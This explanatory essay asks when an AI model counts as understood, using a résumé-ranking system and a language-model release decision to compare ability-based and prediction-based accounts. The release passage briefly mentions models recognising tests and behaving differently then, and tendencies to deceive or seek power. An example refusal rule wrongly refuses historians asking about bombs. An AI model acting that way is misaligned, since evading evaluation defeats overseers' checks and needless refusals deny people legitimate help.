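# When an AI model counts as understood, and whether the criteria depend on the use

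## What it means to ask whether an AI model is understood

An artificial intelligence (AI) model is a computer program that turns an input, such as a question, a photograph or a job application, into an output, such as an answer, a label or a score. Most of the best-known models today are neural networks, which are very large formulas whose numbers a computer has adjusted until the outputs came out right. People often say that nobody understands these systems, or that researchers are starting to. Interpretability research tries to make AI models understandable to people. It has produced many methods but no settled account of what would count as success.

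People disagree about whether an AI model is understood partly because some models are harder to follow than others, and partly because they mean different things by "understood". In the everyday sense, people understand something when they grasp how it works or why it behaves as it does. Philosophers dispute whether that grasp is just a set of abilities, such as being able to predict the thing or repair it.

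### How a neural network gets its behaviour

Programmers write the steps that ordinary software follows. A food-delivery app lets a customer tip the driver because somebody programmed it to, as Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, points out in *The Urgency of Interpretability*. He says that neural networks, by contrast, are "grown" more than they are built.

The basic unit of a neural network, the neuron, is a small piece of arithmetic. It takes in some numbers, multiplies each by a "weight", adds up the results together with a constant, and passes the sum through a simple fixed function:

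output = f(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b)

Here the x's are the incoming numbers, the w's are the weights, b is the constant, and f may be as simple as "replace anything negative with zero". Neurons form layers, each feeding the next. According to OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025), each neuron in an ordinary network connects to thousands of others. Designers choose the layers and the function but not the weights.

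A model's weights start out as random numbers, and training adjusts them. The computer runs an example through the network, compares the output with the desired one, works out for every weight whether a slightly higher or lower value would have reduced the error, and nudges it that way. It repeats this over a very large number of examples. For a language model, the kind of network behind a chatbot, most of the examples are stretches of text and the desired output is whatever comes next. Nobody types in a rule that Dallas is in Texas, so if the finished network contains anything like that rule, it came from these adjustments. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) write in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, that "we specify how models learn, but not what they learn."

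The builders can read all of these numbers. They can also record what every neuron does on a given input, change it, and run the input again, which is far more than a neuroscientist can do with a brain. But reading one weight per second without stopping, a person would need over three hundred years to get through a network with ten billion weights, which is not large by current standards. They would end up with ten billion facts of the form "the connection from this neuron to that one has strength 0.013". Beisbart and Räz (2022), in *Philosophy of science at sea*, a review of the philosophical work on interpretability, attribute the difficulty to so many neurons affecting one another that scientists cannot easily match their activity to anything a person would recognise in the data. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) makes the same point formally,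 since under its definitions any piece of a network counts as an interpretation of itself, though not a very useful one.

Researchers therefore look for parts of a model that have a recognizable meaning. The simplest hope is that each neuron represents one thing. Barez and colleagues say a neuron would stand for "blue" if it were strongly active at the word "blue" and close to zero elsewhere, and if researchers could shift the output towards or away from blue things by turning the neuron up or down. Many neurons instead respond to several things that look unrelated to a human observer.

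A circuit is a group of connected parts that carries out one identifiable computation. OpenAI's researchers isolated one in a small language model trained on Python, a programming language in which a quoted piece of text must end with the same kind of quotation mark, single or double, that opened it. The circuit detects the opening mark, skips the text that follows, and copies the mark to the end. It still did the task when the researchers removed the rest of the model, and the model failed when they deleted the circuit's few connections. Evidence of this kind is rarely clearer, but the researchers had trained the model specially, forcing nearly all its weights to zero, and it is much smaller than the leading commercial models. In 2026, researchers disagreed about how much of a large, ordinary network anyone can follow. Nick Cammarata argues in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that researchers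 can now understand most neurons, while Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center, according to *Media Monitor* (2026), says that less than 0.01% of top models' workings are understood.

### Two cases: a hiring system and a model awaiting release

In *Conceptualizing understanding in explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)*, Speith, Crook and colleagues (2024) use the example of a system that ranks job applicants from their résumés and ability test results. A hiring manager then decides whom to interview based on the ranking.

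Four people have to make different decisions involving the same hiring model. April, whom the company has rejected, has to decide whether to let it go, contest the decision as unfair, or change her application and try again. The hiring manager has to decide whom to invite, including what to do when the system ranks an impressive candidate tenth, and may have to justify the choice later. Sam, an outside auditor, has to decide whether to certify that the system meets a stated standard of fairness, such as favouring applicants from different groups at equal rates. His certification would also cover next year's applicants, whom he will never see. The developer has to decide whether the system needs changing, and where.

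The other case is a company that has trained a new language model and must decide whether to release it, hold it back, or release it with restrictions. Its staff can question the model for as long as they like, but the public will use it in ways the staff did not foresee. Unlike April, who is asking about a single existing output, the company is asking about an open-ended range of outputs that do not exist yet. Barez and colleagues point out that a model may also have learned to recognise when it is being tested and to behave differently then. Amodei hopes that interpretability will one day supply something like a medical scan, which would detect tendencies to deceive or to seek power before a model is released. Without one, the company has to decide on weaker evidence, and it may release a harmful model or withhold a safe and useful one.

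### The four blanks

The question "is the model understood?" has no answer until someone specifies who is doing the understanding, what exactly they are trying to understand, how well they must understand it, and for what purpose. Speith and colleagues argue that what people need to understand varies with the person, the aspect of the system and the goal. They then sort understanding into six groups of abilities.

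Whether a model is understood depends on who is meant to understand it. This is easy to overlook, because people talk as if being understood were a property of the model, like its size. A small decision tree (a chart of yes-or-no questions leading to a verdict) is clear to an engineer but may be opaque to an applicant who has never seen one. In the release case, someone could say "the company understands its model" when two engineers understand it but nobody who votes on the release does.

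The target of understanding also varies. It might be one output, such as April's rejection, or a type of behaviour, such as how the system treats applicants with career gaps. It might also be an internal part, the whole model, or the training that produced it. Understanding one of these may not help with another. The developers of a language model can describe every step of the training procedure they wrote, but this tells them very little about why the model gave a particular answer. Understanding the training can itself mean knowing its steps or knowing whether they will work. *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2016) observed that for simple linear models, which just add up weighted inputs, mathematicians can prove that training will settle on a unique solution. For deep neural networks, they had no such guarantee that the procedure would work on a new problem, even though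 everyone could read the code.

Understanding also comes in degrees. Suppose the hiring system is a decision tree. Speith and colleagues note that someone can explain a ranking partially, by pointing to an influential factor such as education, or completely, by describing every question in the tree and how the questions fit together. OpenAI's researchers could explain the quotation-mark circuit almost fully. They had only partial explanations for more complicated behaviours, but these still helped to predict what the model would do. Whether a partial explanation is good enough depends on what the person wants it for.

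The hardest part of the question to specify is the purpose of the understanding. Lipton suggests that people start asking for interpretability when the score used to train and grade a model leaves out something they care about. For example, a company wants its hiring to be productive, ethical and legal, but only productivity is at all easy to express as a number. Specifying the purpose therefore means identifying which missing thing the understanding is supposed to provide.

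Specifying who understands a system and for what purpose resolves some disagreements. "The developer understands the system well enough to fix its crashes" and "nobody understands it well enough to certify that it is fair" can both be true at once. But one could accept this and still hold that purpose determines only how much understanding is enough, not what understanding is. Beisbart and Räz take a position in between. They hold that people give different weight to different aspects of interpretability because they ask different questions, but that whether a question about a particular aspect has been properly answered is a matter of objective fact.

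### Explanation, transparency and trust

Three neighbouring ideas often stand in for understanding, and each can come apart from it.

A person can be given an explanation and still not understand. The company could send April a correct account of every calculation behind her rank, and she might understand the rank no better than before. She could also memorize a short explanation and repeat it to a lawyer without grasping it. Beisbart and Räz report that many philosophers of science have given up the once common view that understanding is merely a psychological by-product of having an explanation. Some now think that a person can understand a subject without having an explanation of it, and others that understanding why something happened takes abilities beyond knowing the explanation.

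The feeling of having understood is also a poor guide. Beisbart and Räz cite work linking it to overconfidence and hindsight. A smooth explanation can produce the feeling even if it is false. This matters in April's case because the people explaining her rejection may benefit if she goes away satisfied. Lipton gives a human precedent in college admissions, where decisions attributed to virtues like "leadership" have often disguised racial or gender discrimination.

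Transparency, in the plain sense, is access to the workings. *Interpreting "Interpretability" and Explaining "Explainability" in Machine Learning in Physics* (2026) breaks it down into practical questions: whether outsiders can query the model, whether its code and parameters are public, whether anyone has documented the training, and whether others could repeat it. The paper counts these towards a full understanding of a model but keeps them separate from the ability to analyse its computations. That seems right. A company can publish every weight of a language model and thereby give the whole world access to something the whole world cannot follow. In the other direction, a hiring manager with no access to the code may, after two years of use, have a fair idea of how the ranking tends to go wrong. (Lipton uses "transparency" in a stronger sense, for actually grasping the mechanism, which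 is one reason why arguments about it go in circles.)

People may trust a model whether or not they understand it. Lipton remarks that if trust just means confidence that a model will perform well, then a good enough record of accuracy should justify it, and interpretability would serve no purpose. Understanding can also rightly reduce trust. Lipton retells the case of a model that predicted the risk of dying from pneumonia and gave patients with asthma a lower risk than others. Those patients had in fact done better, because doctors treated them more aggressively. A hospital that used the model to decide who could wait would have withheld the treatment that had lowered their risk. Anyone who understood this would trust the model less for that job, even if it had good test scores.

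### An old complaint

Lipton wrote that paper because researchers kept claiming that their models were interpretable without saying what they meant. Lipton reasoned that either everyone agreed on a definition that nobody had written down, or the term was ill-defined and the claims had a "quasi-scientific character". A reading of the literature pointed to the second. Some researchers wanted interpretability so that they could trust a model, while others wanted to find causes in data, apply a model in new settings, inform a human decision-maker or check for fairness. They also used the term differently. Some meant that a person could follow the model's mechanism, and others meant that the model came with an explanation after the fact, in words or pictures, which might not make the mechanism any clearer.

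The two meanings can give opposite verdicts. People routinely explain their decisions, which makes them interpretable by the second standard but not by the first, since nobody can trace a decision through the brain. The popular belief that linear models are easier to interpret than neural networks also depends on the meaning used. A linear model with thousands of heavily processed inputs may be harder to grasp than a compact network. Lipton proposed that every claim about interpretability should fix a specific definition. This would stop people from talking past each other, but it leaves open which definition April or the release committee should care about.

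*Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) proposed another definition of mechanistic interpretability, the branch of the field that studies a network's internal parts and how they cause its behaviour. A year later, Barez and colleagues found that researchers still used "mechanistic interpretability", "concept" and "feature" inconsistently and had not agreed on what a successful result would be.

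## Understanding as a set of abilities

One way to decide when an AI model counts as understood is to ask what understanding is in general and then apply the answer to AI models. Understanding might be the feeling that something suddenly makes sense, having a correct explanation, or a set of abilities. On the last view, understanding the hiring system means being able to do certain things with it. Each view suggests a different way to find out whether Sam, the auditor, understands the system he is about to certify. We could ask him how sure he feels, check what he knows, or set him tasks.

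### The feeling of insight

In 2002 the psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil published experiments on how well people judge their own understanding of everyday things. According to *Understanding, fast and shallow*, participants first learned a seven-point scale, with examples of shallow, partial and deep understanding, and used it to rate how well they understood the workings of 48 items, including zips and can openers. Then they wrote step-by-step explanations of how four of the items worked, with each step causing the next. They also tried to answer a question that required knowing the mechanism, and read an expert's explanation. When they rated themselves again, their ratings had dropped.

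People overrated their understanding of mechanisms more than their knowledge of facts (national capitals), stories (film plots) or procedures (how to cook pasta). *Broad effects of shallow understanding* therefore distinguishes this effect, the illusion of explanatory depth, from general overconfidence. It also suggests that people rate themselves lower after writing an explanation because trying to say, for example, how a zip joins two pieces of cloth shows them the gaps in what they know.

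*Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* suggests a more charitable reading, that people may swap a hard question for an easier one. Someone pairing a phone with a wireless speaker who asks "How does this work?" wants instructions, not an explanation of short-range radio waves. If the participants took the question that way, their first ratings were more reasonable, since most people can operate a zip. But the feeling of understanding would still be a poor criterion, because it would accompany both knowing how to use something and knowing how it works, and people may not be able to tell which they have. A hiring manager who works with the ranking every day, for example, may not know whether they understand how it is produced or only how to use it.

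*Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* (Shiffrin, Stigler and Keil, 2026) argues that scientists, too, usually believe they understand more than they do, and that a mathematical model makes this worse when it predicts well. It also warns that a satisfying explanation can stop a scientist from looking deeper. The paper is an essay with historical cases, and it shares an author, Keil, with the earlier experimental work.

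People can also understand something without having the feeling of understanding it. A mechanic who has repaired the same kind of gearbox for thirty years probably feels nothing in particular while doing it. The feeling is therefore neither sufficient nor necessary for understanding, so Speith and colleagues rule out self-reports as a measure of whether somebody understands an AI system.

### A correct explanation

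On the second account, understanding requires an explanation, which can be right or wrong. Shiffrin and colleagues retell a case from the 1690s, when somebody asked Isaac Newton which of three dice outcomes was the most probable. Newton calculated the right answer, but the reason he then gave in words was mistaken, and anyone who applied it to slightly different versions of the problem would have got wrong answers. It seems fair to say that Newton did not fully understand why his answer was correct, and on the explanation account this is because his explanation was wrong.

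The account's weak point is the case in which April recites a memorized explanation to a lawyer. Its defenders therefore add that the person must "grasp" the explanation, so the account depends on what grasping is. *A New Account of Pragmatic Understanding* (Stuart, 2025) surveys several answers. The philosopher Kareem Khalifa holds that understanding a phenomenon means grasping the web of explanations around it in a way that resembles scientific knowledge. On this view, minimal understanding requires "no special abilities", only ordinary ones such as using the relevant concepts correctly. Knowing why the system ranked April tenth would then be much like knowing any other scientific fact, but would involve more facts.

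Daniel Wilkenfeld explains understanding in terms of mental representations. On his earlier view, people understand a thing when they can make small changes to their mental representation of it and draw useful conclusions about the thing from the modified versions. On his later view, the representation is compressed, and the person must be able to unpack it. A developer who understands the hiring system would have a compact mental picture of it and could use that to work out what would happen if, say, the company stopped counting career gaps.

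Both accounts mention things the person can do, a point Stuart emphasizes. If having a concept means being able to use it, and having the right representation means having one that can be usefully modified, then both accounts already involve abilities. The remaining dispute is whether these abilities are the understanding itself or only something it needs or produces.

### The case for abilities

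Several philosophers make abilities central to understanding. Alison Hills says that a person who understands why something happened can typically follow an explanation of it, put the explanation in their own words, and draw conclusions about similar cases. Stephen Grimm emphasises questions about counterfactual cases, such as what the system would have done if April had listed another degree. Beisbart and Räz report that, for Henk de Regt, understanding includes being able to anticipate what follows from a theory without working through the full derivation. Stuart cites Sven Delarivière and Bart Van Kerkhove for perhaps the plainest version, that the relevant kind of understanding consists simply in having enough abilities of a kind that suits the context.

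The main attraction of this view is that nobody can look at another person's mental representation, so teachers and employers judge it from what people say and do. If a developer answered every question about the hiring system correctly, fixed its faults and foresaw its mistakes, but turned out to picture it as a railway timetable, it would be sensible to conclude that a timetable is a good way to picture it. The ability account can also handle the Newton case, because his explanation would have failed on the variants.

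Speith and colleagues apply this line of thought to AI. They argue that an account of understanding is useful for research on explainable AI if it meets four requirements, and that an account in terms of abilities meets them all. They conclude that researchers should think of understanding in this way because it is useful, and they say explicitly that they are not defining what understanding ultimately is.

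Their first requirement is that the account should have support across the disciplines involved, and they find abilities in nearly all of them. Rozenblit and Keil tested understanding by having people explain devices. Judea Pearl and Dana Mackenzie describe a "ladder" of causal reasoning, from noticing associations to intervening to counterfactual reasoning. Research on pilots and other operators describes perceiving a situation, comprehending it and projecting what comes next. This agreement is real, but it is weaker evidence than it seems. Examiners can only assess what students do, so disciplines that need tests would converge on abilities whatever understanding was. The revised version of Bloom's taxonomy, a classic scheme for educational goals, is also an awkward example, because "understanding" is the name of just one of its six levels, the one above remembering.

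The next requirement is versatility, which means the account must cover the different things that different people need to understand about a system. A list of abilities can easily do this because it can be as long as necessary. The account must also allow experiments. Researchers have already tested people's ability to assess, predict, intervene on and explain models, using methods that later sections examine. But most studies assume that participants can read the material in front of them, and Speith and colleagues know of no study that tests whether anyone can design a model.

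Finally, the account must connect understanding to what society wants from AI, such as fairness. Speith and colleagues distinguish a system's being fair from somebody's knowing whether it is. To know whether the company treated her fairly, April must be able to assess what led to her rejection, especially any influence of protected attributes such as sex. Sam must be able to assess the system's statistics and predict that its outputs will keep meeting the standard. If the system fails, a developer must also be able to change it. The account thus replaces the demand that "people must understand the system so that it is fair" with several demands that somebody could check. This seems to be the best argument for the account, and it holds even if understanding is not really a set of abilities.

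### Six groups of abilities

Speith and colleagues' six groups range from reading a display to building a system.

| Group | What the person can do | In the hiring case |
|---|---|---|
| Recognising | Tell what a piece of information stands for | The manager reads "10" as April's rank |
| Assessing | Judge when an output, or something else about the system, is inadequate, unreasonable or too risky | April judges whether her rejection was appropriate |
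| Predicting | Anticipate, at least roughly, what the system will do with an input | A careers consultant foresees that the system will rank April well |
| Intervening | Act on the system, or on what goes into it, to reach a goal | April tailors her application, or a developer alters the model |
| Explaining | Give the causes of an output, or describe the parts and how they interact | The manager tells April why the system rejected her |
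| Designing | Specify the components, how they fit together and how they meet the requirements | A developer constructs a suitable system from scratch |

Assessing an output differs from predicting it, because a person can notice that an output is absurd without having been able to foresee it. Predicting means working out the likely result of an input, whereas intervening means working out what change would produce a desired result. Explaining differs from intervening in that it requires words. Training a neural network does not count as designing it, because the people who train it do not specify how it works. By this standard, the companies that make the leading language models have not designed them.

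Recognising, in this sense, means taking in what a text, image or number signifies. It gets little attention because it looks trivial. The hiring manager needs to see that the screen shows a rank for a woman named April. The manager can then follow the system's recommendations, even without knowing anything else about the system. A clear display is enough to provide this understanding, without anyone having to look inside the model.

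The ability is no longer trivial when researchers give their tools to other people. Researchers often describe a model with long lists of numbers, tables of correlations, or saliency maps (pictures that highlight the parts of an input that most affected the output). Laypeople may not know what these stand for, especially without labels. Suppose the hiring system shows "0.7" beside April's name. The manager might read it as a 70% chance that she would do the job well, when it means she scored higher than 70% of applicants. That manager could follow the system's recommendation and still misjudge borderline candidates.

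Experimenters usually avoid the problem by recruiting people who already know the format, or by teaching it to them beforehand. This is reasonable if the aim is to study something more demanding, but a good result may not carry over to people without that preparation. A bad result is ambiguous unless the experimenter checks that participants could read the format. If participants with saliency maps cannot predict what a model will do, the maps may contain nothing useful, or the participants may not have known how to read them.

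### The pyramid and its exceptions

Speith and colleagues draw the six groups of abilities as a pyramid, with recognising at the bottom, then assessing, then predicting. Intervening and explaining share the next level because intervening requires technical know-how that explaining may not, and explaining requires putting things into words, which intervening may not. Designing is at the top. The pyramid is meant to show that higher abilities tend to be more demanding and to go with a greater degree of understanding.

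This ordering is only a tendency, as they admit. How hard an ability is to acquire depends on the task. Checking whether one decision relied on a protected attribute may be easier than checking whether the whole system is fair, though both count as assessing. People can also have a higher ability without a lower one. Someone who can explain a system may be unable to judge whether its output was appropriate because they don't know enough about the subject.

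An engineer who knows no medicine might be able to trace every step by which a model classified a particular scan as malignant, while a radiologist who can't follow any of those steps sees at once that the answer is wrong. The pyramid ranks explaining above assessing, but a hospital deciding what to do about the patient would ask the radiologist. It is hard to say which of the two understands the model better, and there may be no need to decide, since they can do different things. We can therefore infer little about a person's other abilities from their highest one, and the pyramid is better read as a rough guide to difficulty than as a scale of understanding. Speith and colleagues accept part of this, since they advise against always aiming for the upper levels.

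### Four difficult cases

A counterexample to the ability account can show that understanding and ability are different things, which matters for saying what understanding is. It can also show that tests of ability give wrong results in practice, which matters to anyone deciding whether Sam is fit to audit. Some counterexamples do one of these but little of the other.

Suppose the developer who knows the hiring system best has an accident that leaves her fully conscious but unable to move or communicate. She can no longer explain or repair the system, but it would be odd to say that she stopped understanding it at the moment of the accident. Someone who holds that understanding is a set of abilities can answer that she still has them and that the injury only blocks their use, since she would explain the system if she could speak. But that is presumably true because of the state of her mind,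 as Wilkenfeld's side argued. The case is a good objection to the view that understanding consists of abilities, but only a minor objection to testing people by their abilities, because tests should allow for disabilities. Speith and colleagues add that where a purpose requires someone to explain a decision or correct a system, understanding that nobody can use is not enough.

A person can parrot an explanation without understanding it. The hiring manager, for example, might memorize three sentences about April's rejection and recite them on request. Speith and colleagues reply that parroting is not explaining, even if it sounds the same. This reply would be circular if "explaining" just meant "saying the right words with understanding", because understanding is what the account is supposed to clarify. They avoid the circle by pointing to a difference in what someone who explains and someone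 who parrots can do. A manager who has only memorized the sentences can't put the explanation another way or say what would have happened with a different application.

For a very small system, the manager might memorize the answers to those questions too. The ability account would then have to say either that he understands the system or that his memory does not amount to the right ability. Someone who thinks understanding requires a certain kind of representation could still say that he doesn't understand it. A large model leaves too much to memorize, so in practice memorized answers are mainly a problem for undemanding tests.

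The lucky guesser is an easier case. If the hiring system says only "invite" or "reject", a person tossing a coin will predict three decisions correctly one time in eight, but twenty in a row less than one time in a million. A longer test therefore deals with luck, but not with lopsided outcomes. If the system rejects nine applicants in ten, a person who always says "reject" will be right 90% of the time without luck or insight. The test should therefore also include applications altered in ways that would change the verdict. Speith and colleagues again recommend asking for predictions on a range of counterfactual cases. Guessing right is not an ability, so this case affects how to test for understanding but not what understanding is.

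In the last case, which is the hard one, Sam keeps a reliable AI assistant open while he works. When anyone asks about the hiring system, he passes the question to the assistant and reads out its reply. If they ask him to rephrase an answer or consider a counterfactual case, he has the assistant do that too, so the follow-up questions that exposed the parrot don't expose him. Speith and colleagues mention people who leave the thinking to a reliable explanation tool, but treat them as another kind of parrot. That seems too quick, because Sam's answers are correct, even on new cases, and not by luck.

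One response is to test Sam without the assistant. But a developer examining a neural network depends on software for almost everything, and nobody thinks she must give up her tools to show that she understands it. Another response is that Sam and the assistant understand the system together, which may be true but does not settle whether Sam understands it himself. A more useful test would be to have the assistant occasionally give him a wrong answer. An auditor who uses the assistant as a tool will sometimes notice that a reply does not fit with the others. If Sam never does, he can report what the assistant says about the hiring system but cannot assess it, and his certificate is only as reliable as the assistant. That could be enough for some purposes. But the claim that Sam himself understands the system looks false, and the ability account does not by itself explain why.

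### Krishnan's objections

The philosopher Maya Krishnan has two objections to the whole approach. One is that abilities are "a consequence of interpretability" and not what it consists in. She made the point about interpretability, and Speith and colleagues consider it as an objection to their account of understanding. The argument, which generalises the case of the silenced developer, is that people can do things with a system because they understand it, so their understanding must be distinct from the abilities it causes.

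Speith and colleagues hardly contest this. They reply that abilities may not capture the concept completely but may capture it well enough to be useful. This gives up the claim about what understanding is but keeps abilities as a test for it. That is reasonable, since a thermometer is useful for detecting an infection even though a high reading is not itself an infection. But if abilities are only evidence of understanding, we have to ask how good that evidence is, and Sam's case shows that it can mislead.

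The other objection would make the test unnecessary. In *Against Interpretability* (2020), Krishnan agrees with Lipton that "interpretability" is ill-defined, and adds that nobody can therefore say whether a given technical feature provides it. Krishnan also argues that in many cases people want interpretability only as a means to another goal, such as avoiding discrimination, and would do better to pursue that goal directly. Insisting on interpretability restricts the search for solutions by "characterizing one possible solution as the problem itself".

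The hiring case gives Krishnan some support. If the standard of fairness is equal rates for different groups, the company can check by counting, and repeat the count next year, without knowing how the model works. Krishnan also warns that a causal explanation may not give people what they wanted. Pedeferri (2021), summarizing Krishnan's paper under the same title, *Against Interpretability*, quotes her comparison with a person who is asked for the reasons behind an answer and describes how their neurons are firing. April might receive a flawless causal explanation of her rejection and still not know whether the company had a good reason for it. Speith and colleagues accept that an explanation may need to come with reasons why the criteria were acceptable.

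They resist the conclusion, though, because the same gaps in understanding get in the way of many different goals, which makes a general description of those gaps worth having. And even when a system meets a goal, people often need to know that it does. Beisbart and Räz make a related point by comparing understanding to money. It may be useful for so many ends that it makes sense to seek it without a particular end in mind. They add that understanding may also be valuable for its own sake.

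The comparison works best when people cannot list their goals in advance. The company releasing a language model is in that position, so it cannot simply measure each outcome it cares about. When there is one measurable goal, such as equal rates of invitation, Krishnan seems to be right that understanding is optional. Her position is also milder than her paper's title suggests, since she writes that she has not made "a decisive case for the abandonment of the concepts". Speith and colleagues say in a footnote that their view may be closer to hers than it looks, because they too start from what each goal requires people to know.

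Transparency, interpretability and explainability have been criticized as empty words. Will Fleisher, a philosopher at Georgetown University, proposes defining all three in terms of understanding. This would simplify the vocabulary, but any vagueness in "understanding" would carry over to the other terms.

### Skills instead of abilities

Stuart thinks the ability account is on the right track but requires too little. His subject is pragmatic understanding, which shows in being able to do something. Seeing is an ability, he points out, yet it does not amount to understanding. Someone with perfect eyesight sees more detail than someone with slightly weaker eyes, but does not thereby understand anything the other doesn't. A radiologist's ability to spot a tumour in an X-ray is different, because the radiologist had to learn it, uses it on purpose and has some control over how.

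Stuart calls abilities of this kind skills. On his account, a person has pragmatic understanding of a system if they have the skills to manipulate it successfully and robustly for their goals and deserve credit for having acquired those skills. He also offers a stricter version, in which the person must correctly recognise that they have the skills, and does not choose between the two. He rejects the philosopher John Bengson's view that such understanding is an intellectual grasp of a method. A four-year study of ecologists found that they often developed their skills before anybody had made the method explicit, and it would be strange to say that they understood nothing until then.

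This provides what was missing in Sam's case. The answers are correct, but the skill behind them is not his, and he deserves credit only for knowing how to use the assistant. Stuart argues that scientists can still increase their understanding with AI as a tool or a collaborator, provided that their own skills grow in the process.

If understanding were only a matter of abilities, the assistant would seem to understand the hiring system, and Stuart notes that some researchers have proposed tests of understanding that an AI could pass through abilities alone. But he denies that current algorithms have pragmatic understanding, because he thinks they are neither aware of what they do nor in control of it, and so cannot earn credit. He acknowledges that this is contentious. A reader who thinks that an AI system can act intentionally could accept the rest of his account and draw the opposite conclusion.

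The requirement of credit is the part most open to doubt, because it makes understanding depend on a person's history. Suppose two auditors are equally good at every task, but one practised for years and the other woke up one morning with the ability. Stuart's account implies that only the first has pragmatic understanding, and many people would hesitate to agree. Easy cases raise a similar difficulty. Stuart allows that an adult who learns a new traffic sign at a glance may have a "deviant" kind of understanding that earns no praise. Much of what Speith and colleagues call recognising would be of this kind.

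For testing, it matters much less how Sam acquired the skill, and an examiner would not normally check how hard he worked for it. The useful part of Stuart's proposal is robustness: one skill is better than another if it still works under more changes in the circumstances. An examiner can check that by changing the applicants, the job or the model and seeing whether Sam's judgement is still sound.

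## Predicting what a model will do

People who understand how something works can usually predict what it will do next. A hiring manager who understood the ranking system could predict roughly where it would place a new application. Many researchers therefore test understanding by asking for predictions. Predictions also have a practical use, since a company with a new language model wants to know how it will respond to the public before anyone uses it.

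*Self-CTRL* (2026) defends this view of explanations with a deliberately crude example. Suppose a model refuses a request if and only if it contains the word "bomb". The rule is a bad one because the model would refuse historians who ask about bombs and would help poisoners. But anyone who knew the rule could predict both kinds of mistake without knowing anything about the network's internals.

### Accuracy with and without an explanation

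A model's simulatability is how well a person can predict its output on inputs they have not seen it handle. To find out whether an explanation improves it, experimenters compare two scores:

simulatability gain = accuracy with the explanation − accuracy without it

The subtraction matters because people can often predict what a model will do without knowing anything about it. A careers consultant who has never seen the hiring system could guess that it ranks an experienced engineer above a beginner, since any sensible system would. *Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?* (2024) warns that it is hard to make sure people use the explanation and not their knowledge of the world.

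An explanation can also reveal the behavior it is supposed to help predict. If it begins "The system rejected this applicant because", anyone can predict the system's decision on that applicant without understanding the system. Experimenters can avoid this by asking about other applicants or by restricting what the explanation contains. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), which uses a trained model as the predictor, supplies only explanations that point to features of the input.

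The same gain can mean different things depending on the starting point. Going from 50% to 52% removes one error in 25, while going from 96% to 98% removes half of them. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, therefore divide the gain by the room for improvement:

normalised gain = (accuracy with − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

A value of 1 means the explanation made prediction perfect, 0 means it made no difference, and a negative value means it misled people.

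### Correcting for lopsided outcomes

Suppose the hiring system this time rejects 85 of 100 applicants. One person always guesses "reject". Another studies the applications and correctly predicts 77 of the 85 rejections and 10 of the 15 acceptances.

| Predictor | Rejections right (of 85) | Acceptances right (of 15) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always says "reject" | 85 | 0 | 85% |
| Studies the applications | 77 | 10 | 87% |

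The two people seem about equally good. Cohen's kappa, a statistic for how far two sets of judgements agree beyond chance, separates them:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is how often a person would match the system if they gave the same number of each answer but in random order. The first person says "reject" every time, so chance agreement is 1.00 × 0.85 + 0 × 0.15 = 0.85. That equals the observed agreement, so kappa is 0.

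The second person says "reject" 82 times (the 77 correct rejections plus the 5 acceptances they missed) and "accept" 18 times. Chance agreement is 0.82 × 0.85 + 0.18 × 0.15 = 0.724, which gives

κ = (0.87 − 0.724) / (1 − 0.724) = 0.146 / 0.276 ≈ 0.53

The two-point difference in accuracy did not show that the second person found two thirds of the acceptances and the first found none. But the second person also predicted acceptance for eight people the system rejected, a mistake the first never made. A consultant who relied on those predictions would give eight applicants false hope. Kappa doesn't show whether that is worse than discouraging five applicants who would have succeeded, so the table is still worth checking.

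### Typical, altered and unfamiliar cases

A good score on one kind of case may not carry over to another. Typical cases are applicants like last month's. Counterfactual cases are altered ones, such as April's application with the career gap removed. Counterfactual cases are more revealing because a tester can separately change features that usually go together in real applications, such as an expensive university and an unpaid internship.

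Cases unlike any the person has seen before matter most to a company releasing a language model. Barez and colleagues say that nobody fully understands how today's networks behave in unfamiliar situations. Testing whether people can predict this behaviour is also difficult, because an experimenter can only include situations that somebody has thought of.

*Evaluating Explainable AI* (Hase and Bansal, 2020) describes the first careful tests of whether explanations help people predict a model's outputs in typical and counterfactual cases. In these tests, 32 students with some training in computing or statistics made over 2,100 predictions. The models classified film reviews as positive or negative, and people as earning more or less than $50,000. For typical cases, students studied examples of a model's outputs, predicted its outputs on new inputs, then saw the same examples with explanations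 and predicted again. Hase and Bansal kept the explained examples separate from the test questions. They also balanced the cases the model got right and wrong, so that students could not succeed just by classifying the inputs correctly themselves.

Only two of the five kinds of explanation clearly helped students predict the model's output in any test. LIME, which approximates a model's behaviour near one input with a simple weighted sum, raised accuracy on the income data by about 11 points. Showing students a similar example from the model's memory, along with the features that mattered, raised accuracy on counterfactual cases by about 10 points. Even these results need caution, because Hase and Bansal made twenty comparisons and chance alone would produce about one apparent success. Students' ratings of the explanations did not predict which ones helped.

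### Which algorithms people can predict

Popowski, Vasconcelos and colleagues (2026), in *People Can Accurately Predict Behavior of Complex Algorithms*, asked what people can predict without any explanation. They assigned 1,250 people to 25 algorithms that ranked political posts from a social media site, about 50 to each. Participants looked at a ranked feed and tried to work out the rule. They then practised predicting which of two new posts the algorithm would rank higher, with feedback. Finally, they made these predictions without feedback, where guessing would be right 50% of the time.

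The researchers theorized that people can predict an algorithm if and only if it is available, compact and aligned. An algorithm is available if the idea behind it comes easily to mind, compact if it forms a single idea, and aligned if the person and the algorithm apply the idea in the same way. Participants averaged 85% on algorithms that met all three conditions and 54% on the rest. Even the least predictable algorithm in the first group (79.6%) was easier to predict than the most predictable one in the second (61.6%).

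The algorithm's complexity had little effect on how well people could predict its output. People could predict a ranking by writing quality, which a large language model had scored, but not a ranking by the number of first-person pronouns, which takes a few lines of code. This is good evidence that complex models can be predictable.

The result is weaker evidence for the theory itself, because people who have the right idea and apply it as the algorithm does will predict correctly almost by definition. It is more informative that people rarely found the right idea. Only 133 of the 1,250 described the rule well, and 125 of those had an algorithm that met all three conditions. The researchers also decided themselves which algorithms met which conditions, and they used pairs of posts that the algorithm ranked far apart. A chatbot's behaviour as a whole is probably not compact in their sense,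 since no single idea covers it.

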